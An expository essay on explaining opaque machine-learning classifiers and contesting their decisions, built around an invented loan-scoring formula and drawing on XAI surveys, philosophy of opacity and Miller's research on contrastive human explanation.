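# Explaining opaque machine-learning classifiers and contesting their decisions

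## Classifiers, automated decisions and the kinds of explanation

A classifier is a program that uses recorded facts about a case to assign it to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Each fact it uses, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and schools to look for cheating in exams. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the classifier and is responsible for the decision, and the person affected is the individual the decision is about.

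Classifiers are often opaque to the people they affect, who cannot follow how they get from features to output. The sociologist Jenna Burrell has traced this opacity to secrecy, lack of technical training and the workings of the models themselves. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make such systems understandable. *A Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kabir, Hossain and Andersson, 2025) traces the field's roots to the expert systems of the 1970s. One of these, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections from if-then rules, and its users could see the chain of rules behind a diagnosis. Later models learned from data and predicted better, but nobody could follow how they reached a result in the same way. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme to build models that were both accurate and explainable.

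### From past cases to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but cannot observe this on the day of the application. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) hold that decision-makers are ordinarily in this position, so they must rely on measured features that correlate with the property they care about.

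Training supplies the link between the two. The lender collects past loans whose outcome it knows. Each one is a pair: the borrower's features, x, and a label, y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm takes in these pairs and returns a function r, which gives any set of features a number, the score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, use the method of least squares as a simple case. The algorithm looks for the function that makes this sum as small as possible:

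(r(x₁) − y₁)² + (r(x₂) − y₂)² + … + (r(xₙ) − yₙ)²

With unlimited data, the best score for a set of features would be the share of people with those features who repay, or P(Y = 1 | X = x). In practice, developers can only approximate this share, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and past records cannot cover them all. They therefore check the approximation on test data, cases they kept out of training.

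To turn a score into a decision, the lender must choose a threshold and approve the applicants who score above it. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold is one half, which produces the fewest errors. In lending they rarely cost the same. Suppose an unpaid loan costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. Approving someone who will repay with probability p then has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − p), while refusing that person has an expected cost of p. Approval is cheaper only when p is above 4/5, so this lender's policy is to refuse an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues use the philosophers' term "inductive risk" for the possibility of error that a decision-maker accepts in this way, and they treat its level as an ethical choice, which more data cannot settle.

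The decision can also depart from the lender's own policy. The model only estimates the probability of repayment, and the estimate may be poor for a particular person. The applicant's file may contain wrong figures. Credit scores also vary more between bureaus than their precision suggests. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart at the three large US credit bureaus. Wrongful refusals don't get corrected over time, because people who are refused a loan have no chance to show that they would have repaid it.

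### A loan score that the applicant cannot see

An invented lender scores its applicants as follows, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

Score = 10 + income + 3 × years in job − k × debt

The value of k is 3 for people who have been under three years in the job and 2 for others. The lender approves a score of 50 or more. Its records show one applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 6 and 2 years in the job:

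10 + 40 + (3 × 2) − (3 × 6) = 38

The lender refuses the loan. The applicant cannot see the formula.

This score is a number of points, not a probability, but the threshold works the same way. Barocas and colleagues note that a risk score need not come from data, and give the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, with a cut-off at 30. Real credit scores can closely resemble the invented one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a 2011 technical report by the US scoring company FICO, which trained its credit models with logistic regression. This method adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The features included the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

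Even in this small formula, the effect of debt varies between applicants. A thousand euros of debt lowers one applicant's score by three points and another's by two, depending on how long each has held a job.

### How surveys sort the methods

An employee of the lender could answer the applicant's question by handing over the formula. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read how it reaches an output. Many classifiers in use are not interpretable, and the usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, distinguishes the two approaches by whether the developer restricts the learning algorithm to models that people can read, which is necessary for an interpretable model but not for a post hoc explanation.

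Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the score of 38, and a global explanation covers the whole model. A correct local explanation can mislead anyone who generalises from it. For example, the applicant may learn that each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by three points, which is true for this application but false for everyone with three years or more in the job.

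Explanation methods also differ in the access they need. Model-specific methods use the model's internals, such as its weights or the branches of a decision tree, while model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs. According to Molnar, model-agnostic methods take a sample of cases, change something in them, collect the model's outputs for the changed cases, and aggregate the results. Someone with permission to query the lender's system could enter the applicant's file with debts of 5, 6 and 7 thousand, get back scores of 41, 38 and 35, and work out, without seeing the formula, that each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by three points. The best-known methods of this type, LIME and those based on Shapley values, produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in an output.

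Guidotti and colleagues grouped research in the field by the problem it addresses: imitating an entire opaque model with a readable one, explaining a single output, showing how the model behaves (in a plot, for instance), or building a readable model from the start. An imitation can be judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the opaque model computes. They calculate fidelity like accuracy, but with the opaque model's outputs in place of the true outcomes. A small decision tree that agrees with a lender's classifier on 95 applicants out of 100 has a fidelity of 95% no matter how many of those applicants the classifier gets wrong, so high fidelity is not evidence that a decision was right.

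None of these boundaries is sharp. Molnar points out that multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, yet surveys normally list Shapley values as a model-agnostic, post hoc method. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a method that works only on decision trees, but it can be used for any classifier if a tree first imitates that classifier with high enough fidelity.

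### What "interpretability" and "explanation" have meant

The distinctions are much more settled than the terms for them. Lipton found in 2016 that researchers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word, and that their motives for wanting interpretability sometimes conflicted. He concluded that the term covered several ideas and divided them into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person can step through all of it, whether each part has a plain meaning, and whether the training procedure is well understood. Post hoc explanation concerns whatever else one can learn from the model, such as which past cases resemble the present one. On this view, no type of model is inherently readable, and a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

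Guidotti and colleagues defined an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans. These two requirements conflict when the model is complicated. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treated interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active one, covering any step taken to clarify how the model functions. They also defined explainability relative to a particular audience. The loan formula, for example, is clear to a credit analyst but may not be clear to the applicant.

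Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares about a dozen published definitions. Tim Miller treats the two words as equivalent. Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models whose form the designer has constrained, and "explanation" for a second model that replicates most of an opaque model's behavior. Nicholas Berente and colleagues treat explainability as a property of the algorithm and interpretability as dependent on the particular person, which is nearly the reverse of Barredo Arrieta's usage. A lender that calls its system "explainable" could mean any of these things.

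### The field in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys keep the older distinctions and add others. Kabir and colleagues selected 101 of 3,173 papers for review and sorted methods in six ways. The right-hand column of the table below applies each way of sorting to the loan.

| Basis of sorting | Kinds | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interpretable from the start, or post hoc | The formula itself, or an account produced afterwards by another program |
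| Scope | Global or local | How debt counts for all applicants, or why this one scored 38 |
| Dependence on the model | Specific or agnostic | Reading k from the formula, or entering test applications |
| Form of output | Features, examples or images | The points lost to debt, or a similar applicant whom the lender approved (images do not apply) |
| Audience | Expert or layperson | A report for the lender's analysts, or a letter to the applicant |
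| Interaction | Static or interactive | A fixed letter, or a web page for trying out other figures |

Explanation methods are still classified mainly by timing, scope and dependence on the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing tissue images, treats these as independent axes, but most methods in pathology are post hoc, model-specific and local. *GFGE* (2026) notes that richer frameworks also record who the stakeholders are and what access they have to the model, which matters to an applicant who has no access.

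Many explanation methods exist, but far fewer are in general use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 surveys and counted over 100 methods, about 82% of which appeared in fewer than five surveys. The main model-agnostic methods fall into a few families. Some extract if-then rules, some fit a simple model or compute feature attributions for one case, and some plot how the output changes with a feature. Others search for counterfactual explanations, which state how the features would have had to differ for the output to change.

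### Three purposes of explanation

Applicants may want explanations for different purposes, which sorting methods by technique does not show. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) considers explanations for understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes a similar three-way division but replaces understanding with justification.

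Justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it may be applied to. For the loan score, a regulator might ask whether people who score above 50 repay more often, whether the score works equally well for different groups, and why the lender treats debt differently at three years in the job. The evidence is a track record over many cases, which experts have to produce. The burden of proof lies with the developers and the decision-maker.

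Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. The applicant accepts the refusal as correct and wants to know how to get approved. The assumption, as Freiesleben and colleagues put it, is that the applicant really would not have repaid the loan, and good advice changes that as well as the decision. But advice can also change only the score. Lipton observed that borrowers could improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending, which would not make them any more able to repay.

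Contestation means challenging a past decision as mistaken or unlawful to have it reviewed or reversed. European data protection law gives people a right to do this for certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote describe contestation as an adversarial setting. The person affected has to find the error, while the decision-maker holds the information and may have reasons to keep the error hidden. Lipton suggested in 2016 that an explanation would need to make claims that someone could show to be false, and come with a way to change the decision if they are, to be useful in such a dispute. For example, a lender meets the first condition by saying "Our records show a debt of 6,000 euros", but not by saying "Your profile does not match our lending criteria".

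Researchers have given contestation much less attention than recourse. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues collected nine goals of explanation from the literature up to 2019, including trust, fairness and privacy, but not contesting a decision. In 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues still found few detailed technical treatments of contestation, which they blame on the lack of a clear definition.

Current definitions set different standards of success. Huang and Grote require only that the information show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues require evidence that should make the decision-maker reverse the decision. Suppose an applicant produces a payslip showing an income of 45, where the lender has recorded 40. The lender ought to reopen the file because the record is wrong, but the corrected score is 43 and the refusal stands. The payslip therefore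 meets the first standard but not the second.

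## What makes a classifier opaque

The right remedy for a classifier's opacity depends on its cause. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three causes: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the way machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful. The paper covers classifiers that sort and rank people or their messages, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores.

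### Three causes and their remedies

Companies and states often keep their systems secret. A lender may want to protect its formula from competitors, stop applicants from gaming it, or avoid scrutiny. The applicant then sees the decision but not the calculation, and usually not the data that went into it. The remedy is disclosure, either to the public or, if the lender has a good reason to keep the formula secret, to an independent auditor who examines it in confidence. Companies may resist even a confidential audit by claiming trade secrecy in court.

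Lack of training is a separate source of opacity. A program that a company publishes in full is still opaque to most of the people it affects, because reading code is a specialist skill. Burrell recommends wider education in coding and computational thinking. She also wants computer scientists to work with lawyers and social scientists, so that people can benefit from training they do not have.

Because of how machine learning works, a classifier can be opaque even to a skilled reader with full access to it. Training sets the model's parameters to minimise error on past cases, often in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, one for each feature. Nothing in this procedure favours parameters that match the concepts people reason with, and Burrell traces the opacity to this mismatch. The remedy is either a simpler model that people can read directly or a post hoc explanation of the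 complicated one.

### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

Burrell illustrated the mismatch by running and altering the code of two small classifiers. One recognises handwritten digits with a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. It has a hidden layer between the input and output, and training alone determines what the units in that layer do.

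A person explaining how to recognise a 7 would probably mention a horizontal bar and a slanting stroke, and for an 8, two closed loops. Burrell displayed the weights of the network's hidden units as pictures to see which parts of an image each unit responds to, but the pictures showed patches of light and dark that did not correspond to bars, strokes or loops. Neither secrecy nor lack of training explains the difficulty, because nobody had concealed anything and Burrell could read the code. The network was also far smaller than commercial ones.

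The spam filter is mathematically much simpler. It reduces an email to a list of the vocabulary words it contains, ignoring their order. Training gives every word a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words present and labels the email as spam if the total is above a threshold, using the same kind of arithmetic as the loan score. Suppose "click" has a weight of 0.5, "our" 0.4 and "meeting" −0.6. An email with only these three vocabulary words totals 0.3, and anyone can check the sum.

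People recognise spam by its genre, such as the letter from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of a foreign country. A spam filter that adds up word weights has no representation of that story. A word as ordinary as "our" can count heavily towards spam, and the result for a long email is the sum of many small contributions, few of which look like reasons. So a model can be readable at every step and still not provide an explanation that people would accept. This can happen with a plain weighted sum as well as with a neural network.

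### Why one remedy leaves the other causes in place

The loan score from the previous section is secret but simple, with three features that each have a familiar meaning. If the lender disclosed the formula and the applicant's file, the applicant could recalculate the score of 38 and see that debt had taken away 18 points and that the total was 12 points short. Disclosure alone would therefore remove the opacity for anyone who can do the arithmetic. The other remedies, training in statistics and a simpler formula, would not help as long as the lender kept the formula secret.

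Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that uses 400 features, and publishes every weight. The model is no longer secret, but most applicants cannot read the weights. A statistician can read them but still cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused. Burrell suggests simplifying such models by keeping only the features that matter most to the outcome. She also suggests testing the outputs for discrimination without trying to follow how the model produces them. Such a test could show that the lender refuses one group more often than another, but not whether a particular applicant's refusal was a mistake.

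Post hoc explanations can also be opaque for the first two reasons. The lender may keep an explanation for internal use, or send the applicant a chart that only an analyst can interpret. A lender that blames the complexity of its model may in fact be keeping a simple formula secret, and an applicant who cannot see the model cannot tell whether it is complex.

### What a person would have to know

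Humphreys (2009) gave an influential definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being that person is. The loan score is opaque to the applicant today but would stop being so after disclosure. A network with billions of weights may be essentially opaque to every human.

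Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide "knowing" into two abilities. A person must be able to access each step that supports the result and to survey the steps, which means checking them all within a finite time. Secrecy prevents access, and scale makes surveying impossible in practice even when every step is accessible.

Seeing how a classifier's steps combine is harder than checking each one. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that speed is not the real obstacle, because a computer can log its steps for someone to read later. With enough patience, a person could work out the response of every unit in a small network that recognizes digits and still not know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each unit contributed.

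Creel distinguishes three things that a person might know about a computation, and argues that it is possible to know any one of them without the others:

- The algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. In the loan example this is the formula and the threshold.
- The code, meaning how a program carries out those rules. The lender's program might, for instance, round two years and eleven months in a job up to three years instead of down to two. At three years k drops from 3 to 2, so with an income of 40 and a debt of 6 the score would be 10 + 40 + (3 × 3) − (2 × 6) = 47 instead of 38.
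- The run, meaning what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For the applicant, this includes the figures the lender actually entered.

Knowing the intended algorithm does not guarantee that the code is right. Creel cites cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that the field had not known about, even though experts used both packages routinely.

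Errors in the data are even harder to find from the algorithm or the code. Creel's example is the risk scores that some US courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Many of these scores count prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores carry that bias into sentencing. A defendant would not find the bias by studying the algorithm and the code, and would have to know how the data was collected. Likewise, a lender that publishes its formula but withholds an applicant's file has not disclosed the numbers it put into the formula.

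Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and considers only the opacity that skilled users face. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, considers other people too. Building on Humphreys, Zednik argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, whose role determines what they need to know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "opacity" both for a property of systems and for the situation of the people dealing with them. Zednik clearly uses it in the second sense.

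Zednik works through the roles for a system that assesses loan risk:

| Person | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | The required format, such as year before month in a date of birth |
| Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a high risk |
| Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Past borrower whose record served as training data | Which personal data the system holds |
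| Software engineer | Which internal variables link inputs to outputs |
| Regulator | Whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk |

Zednik then separates questions about *what* a system does (which output it returns for which inputs) from questions about *why* it does so (which regularities in the world its behaviour reflects). On this account, applicants are concerned with the why. They may learn that a low income led to the refusal, but they are not entitled to know how the lender represents and processes their data, because the structures that do this belong to the company.

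This division is too narrow for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the lender truthfully explains that applicants with high debts repay less often, and that debt counted against this applicant. That answers the why-question but does not show whether the lender recorded the right debt or deducted the right number of points. To check, the applicant needs the recorded debt and the rule for deducting points, and the rule is part of Zednik's "what".

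### The objection that people are opaque too

A bank employee who refuses a loan after an interview can give a reason, but it may not be what led to the refusal. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed evidence that much human decision-making has this kind of transparency problem. They argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. When people justify their actions, they refer to their beliefs and aims and leave out the workings of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same sort of justification from an automated system, without an account of its internal structure.

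In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the objection as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. Hill disputes the second premise because the worry is that these systems are opaque in a very different way from people, which could be true even if both were equally opaque. The digit network is an example. We do not know exactly how another person recognises an 8, but we can expect that person to understand what we mean by a loop, and we cannot expect this of the network.

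Zednik replies that the objection does not account for the many kinds of people who deal with a system. An engineer who has to repair a classifier, for example, needs to know about its internals even if an applicant does not. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard, but only for certain kinds of situations.

The objection is convincing against a demand that lenders explain every weight in a model, since nobody asks a bank employee for the equivalent. It is much weaker against a demand for the file and the lending rule, which an applicant could reasonably request from a human decision-maker too. An applicant can also show an employee a new document and ask them to reconsider, whereas a classifier will return the same score until somebody changes the record. If human decisions are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues believe, one could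 equally conclude that banks should explain those better too.

### The objection that a good record is enough

People trust many things they do not understand, because those things have worked before. Durán and Formanek develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, while a lucky cup from an unreliable machine does not. Similarly, researchers may believe the results of a reliable computer simulation even though nobody can follow all its steps.

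Durán and Formanek name four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which looks at whether models with different structures agree on a result.
3. The history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
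4. Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Researchers must also have reasons to trust these checks. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

They write about simulation, but they expect much of the argument to hold for other uses of computers if suitable checks exist. In lending, verification is fairly easy, because an auditor can enter the applicant's file and see whether the program returns 38. Validation is harder, because the lender cannot count the good customers it turned away unless it approves some low scorers as an experiment.

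Past performance also has to carry over to new applicants. Huang and Grote explain that error on test data is a good guide to error in use only under certain conditions, such as a large enough test set and future cases that come from the same distribution. Models that did very well in testing have failed in use because the population changed or because they relied on a misleading correlation.

Huang and Grote cite Eamon Duede for the point that opacity does not matter when reliability rests on testing alone, but Duede's position gives lenders less support than this suggests. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity is harmless when a model's output only guides a search and people justify the final result by other means. In one example, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, so they trained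 a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection seemed likely. They then worked out which geometric properties contributed most to the predictions and used these to formulate a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture does not depend on what happened inside the network.

According to Duede, opacity becomes a problem when a model's output is itself the finding or the basis of a high-stakes decision. If a decision-maker cannot explain why the model recommended one option over another, others can reasonably doubt that the decision is justified. Success on test data provides some justification, but most scientific disciplines require more.

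The same classifier can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how it is used. A welfare office might use one to choose which files to inspect. If an inspector then finds a forged payslip, the case against the claimant rests on the payslip, and it makes no difference how the classifier picked the file. The lender has no such independent evidence and refuses the loan because the score is 38.

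### One refusal among many

Reliability is a property of a process over many cases, and a person who contests a decision is concerned with one. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lender, and 800 of them would repay:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 770 | 20 | 790 |
| Refused | 30 | 180 | 210 |

The classifier is right about 950 of 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 95%. But 30 of the 210 people it refused would have repaid, so one in seven refusals is wrong. That is higher than the 5% overall error rate implied by the lender's headline figure, and it is the rate a refused applicant should care about.

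The lender cannot tell from either number which 30 people it wrongly refused. The record is still a reasonable answer to an applicant who has nothing to add to the file, since six out of seven such refusals are correct and the lender cannot tell this applicant from the others. Whether a one-in-seven risk of wrongful refusal is acceptable is then a question about the lender's policy that concerns all 210 people equally.

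The record is a much weaker response to an applicant who has specific evidence. Suppose the applicant who scored 38 can prove that the debt was 2,000 euros on the day of the application, and that the lender's figure of 6,000 was out of date. The 95% is an average over all files, and the classifier may do far worse on those with a wrong debt figure. Nobody needs to estimate how much worse in this case, because the score can be recalculated with the correct debt. It is 10 + 40 + (3 × 2) − (3 × 2) = 50, which meets the lender's threshold.

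## How people explain things to one another

A lender could give a refused applicant a formula, a file or an accuracy figure, but people rarely explain things to one another that way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which appeared in a journal in 2019, reviews research on everyday explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications for it. He started from the complaint that most researchers who built explanation methods relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is and rarely cited the social sciences. Miller described this as "the inmates running the asylum", because these researchers understood the models better than anyone and so were poor judges of what would help a layperson.

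Miller's review covers explanations of particular events, such as one refusal, not general theories. He separates finding the causes of an event from conveying some of them to another person and, in his view, most technical work had dealt only with the first task. Someone who receives a complete chain of causes may still have to work out the explanation alone.

### Why this rather than that

People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected. Miller calls the event the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". Speakers often leave the foil unstated. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a poor answer if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

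The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) set out a "difference condition" in 1990. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of small animals. Its bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but bees have four wings and flies have two. If someone asks why the program called a picture a bee rather than a fly, a good answer cites the number of wings, not the number of legs, although the program uses both.

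Experiments support the idea that people explain things by contrast. Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed people robots of different categories and asked some of them to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished the categories. However, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not all why-questions have a foil, because some people, usually out of curiosity, want the whole causal story. An applicant who suspects a mistake but does not know where it is may want the same thing.

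### Choosing a few causes

Even a short story contains more causes than anyone would list. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story, a few paragraphs long, about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton later diagrammed its causal chain, which had over 20 events and 30 causes. In one version, Mr Jones takes an unusual route home, and in another he takes his normal route but leaves early. Kahneman and Tversky asked readers to imagine being his family and complete a sentence beginning "If only". Readers tended to mentally undo whatever was unusual in their version. When asked to imagine being the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done.

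Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people explain an event by selecting its abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seals make a good explanation, since oxygen is present at every shuttle launch. People also prefer explanations that cite deliberate acts over accidents, and acts that break a rule over acts that do not. Samland and Waldmann described a department where assistants may take pens from a cupboard but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and none are left. Participants rated the professor's act as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant's.

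What counts as abnormal depends on who is explaining. The applicant's debt and the lender's threshold of 50 are both necessary for the refusal. The lender applies the threshold to everybody, so it will probably treat the threshold as background, like oxygen in a fire, and name the debt as the cause. An applicant whose previous bank accepted lower scores could reasonably name the threshold instead.

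### Causes before probabilities

Miller summarizes the third finding as "probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates the evidence. He accepts that a good explanation should be true or likely, but argues that statistics alone do not satisfy people. A student who asks why an exam paper received 50% will not be content to hear that most students scored about 50%. A reason why most students did badly would be better, and a reason why this paper lost marks would be better still.

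People also prefer simple explanations, sometimes even when a more complex one is more likely. Lombrozo described a patient to participants whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several separate ones. Without any figures on likelihood, participants chose the single disease. When Lombrozo supplied figures showing that the combination was more likely, this preference weakened but did not disappear.

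This is awkward for a lender whose classifier learned correlations from past loans. Saying "Applicants like you often fail to repay" is the same type of answer as citing the exam average. The lender can say what lowered the score but usually does not know what would cause this applicant to default.

### Explanation as conversation

Hilton argued that explaining is a form of conversation and follows its rules. The philosopher Paul Grice had set out these rules as four maxims: say only what you believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. A good explainer therefore leaves out what the listener already knows.

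Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows, using a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants read about both George and the circumstances of the fight, then explained the assault to someone they believed knew about only one of these, or neither. They chose causes that the listener had not heard about.

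Saying too much can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about David, predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect vanished in a later study in which participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random from David's history. People had apparently assumed that the facts were mentioned for a reason.

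### The applicant and the colleague

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) formally defines the difference condition using structural causal models, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. These models consist of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. To test whether a variable is a cause, one changes its value, keeps the rest as they were, and recalculates. In simple cases like the loan, a feature is a cause of the decision if a different value would have changed the decision.

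Miller distinguishes two questions. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not. "Why P here but Q there?" compares two things that both happened. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague?" is asking about two real decisions. Suppose these are the lender's records:

| | Applicant | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 40 |
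| Debt (thousands of euros) | 6 | 3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 |
| Points lost per thousand of debt (k) | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 38 | 53 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The answer takes three steps:

1. Find the causes of the refusal. An income of 52, a debt of 2 or four years in the job would each have raised the score to 50, so all three features are causes.
2. Find the causes of the approval. An income of 30, a debt of 5 or only two years in the job would each have put the colleague below 50, so all three are causes here too.
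3. Remove every cause that has the same value in both cases. Income drops out.

The explanation is that the applicant has a debt of 6 and two years in the job, while the colleague has a debt of 3 and three years in the job. The explanation leaves out the colleague's different surname because it has no effect on either decision.

Miller proves that swapping in all the differing values also swaps the outcome. With a debt of 3 and three years in the job, the applicant would score 53. Either change alone gives a score of 47, which is not enough. A lender that mentioned only the debt would be citing a real cause, but an applicant who then cut the debt to 3 would still get a refusal.

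If the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", there are no colleague's figures to compare with, so someone has to construct a case in which the lender would have approved the application. The first step above gives three such cases, and a counterfactual explanation requires choosing among them.

The definitions also cover cases where the rule changed. Suppose the colleague had the same figures as the applicant but applied when the threshold was 35. Their features don't differ, so the explanation must be the change in threshold. That change may matter a great deal to someone who suspects unequal treatment, and a list of the applicant's own features would not reveal it.

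Temple objected in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as "Why P and not Q?", so contrastive questions need no separate theory. Peter Lipton replied that answering the two questions requires different knowledge. In Miller's example, someone who knows only how many wings the insect has can explain why the program chose "bee" rather than "fly", but cannot give all the causes of either "bee" or "not fly". Lipton's reply seems right, and it explains why contrastive answers are short.

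Such a model describes the causes of the program's output. The program labels an animal a spider because it has eight legs, although its genes make it a spider. Similarly, a short time in a job lowers the applicant's score whether or not it makes people less likely to repay.

### What a challenger can miss

Miller's findings describe what people offer and accept as explanations. But an applicant who disputes a refusal needs information that would expose any mistake in the decision, and a satisfying explanation may not contain it.

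A convincing explanation may be false. A lender could tell an applicant that a missed payment led to the refusal, although its formula does not use missed payments. This explanation is simple, names a cause and fits what people believe about credit. Miller acknowledges that explainers sometimes want to persuade, and suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be preferable if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. The explainer is then seeking trust from a listener who wants to understand. For a person contesting a decision, it is unacceptable to receive a less likely explanation because it is more convincing.

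Grice's first maxim is not to say what one believes to be false, and Hilton treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Most of the research can fairly be read the same way, with simplicity and abnormality serving only to choose among true causes. On that reading, someone still has to check the explanation's fidelity separately, because the listener's satisfaction doesn't establish it.

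A true explanation can still hide an error by leaving something out. Suppose the applicant earns 52, but the lender recorded 40 by mistake. The correct score is 50, and the lender should have approved the loan. The colleague earns 40, the same as the recorded figure, so the comparison leaves out income and cites only debt and years in the job. Everything the lender says is accurate, but the applicant does not find out about the mistake. The rule against telling people what they already know has the same effect. An explainer who follows it would not tell applicants their own income, but applicants do not know what income the lender has on file.

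According to Miller, an incomplete explanation can be addressed through further conversation. The applicant can choose another foil and ask, for example, why the score was 38 rather than the 50 that an income of 52 would give. That question would reveal the error, but only an applicant who already suspected the income figure and knew the formula would think to ask it. Sending the whole file with the explanation is more reliable. This has no drawback when there are three features, but with 400, Tetlock and Boettger's results suggest that the irrelevant entries would weaken the effect of the important ones, so the applicant would also need help reading the file.

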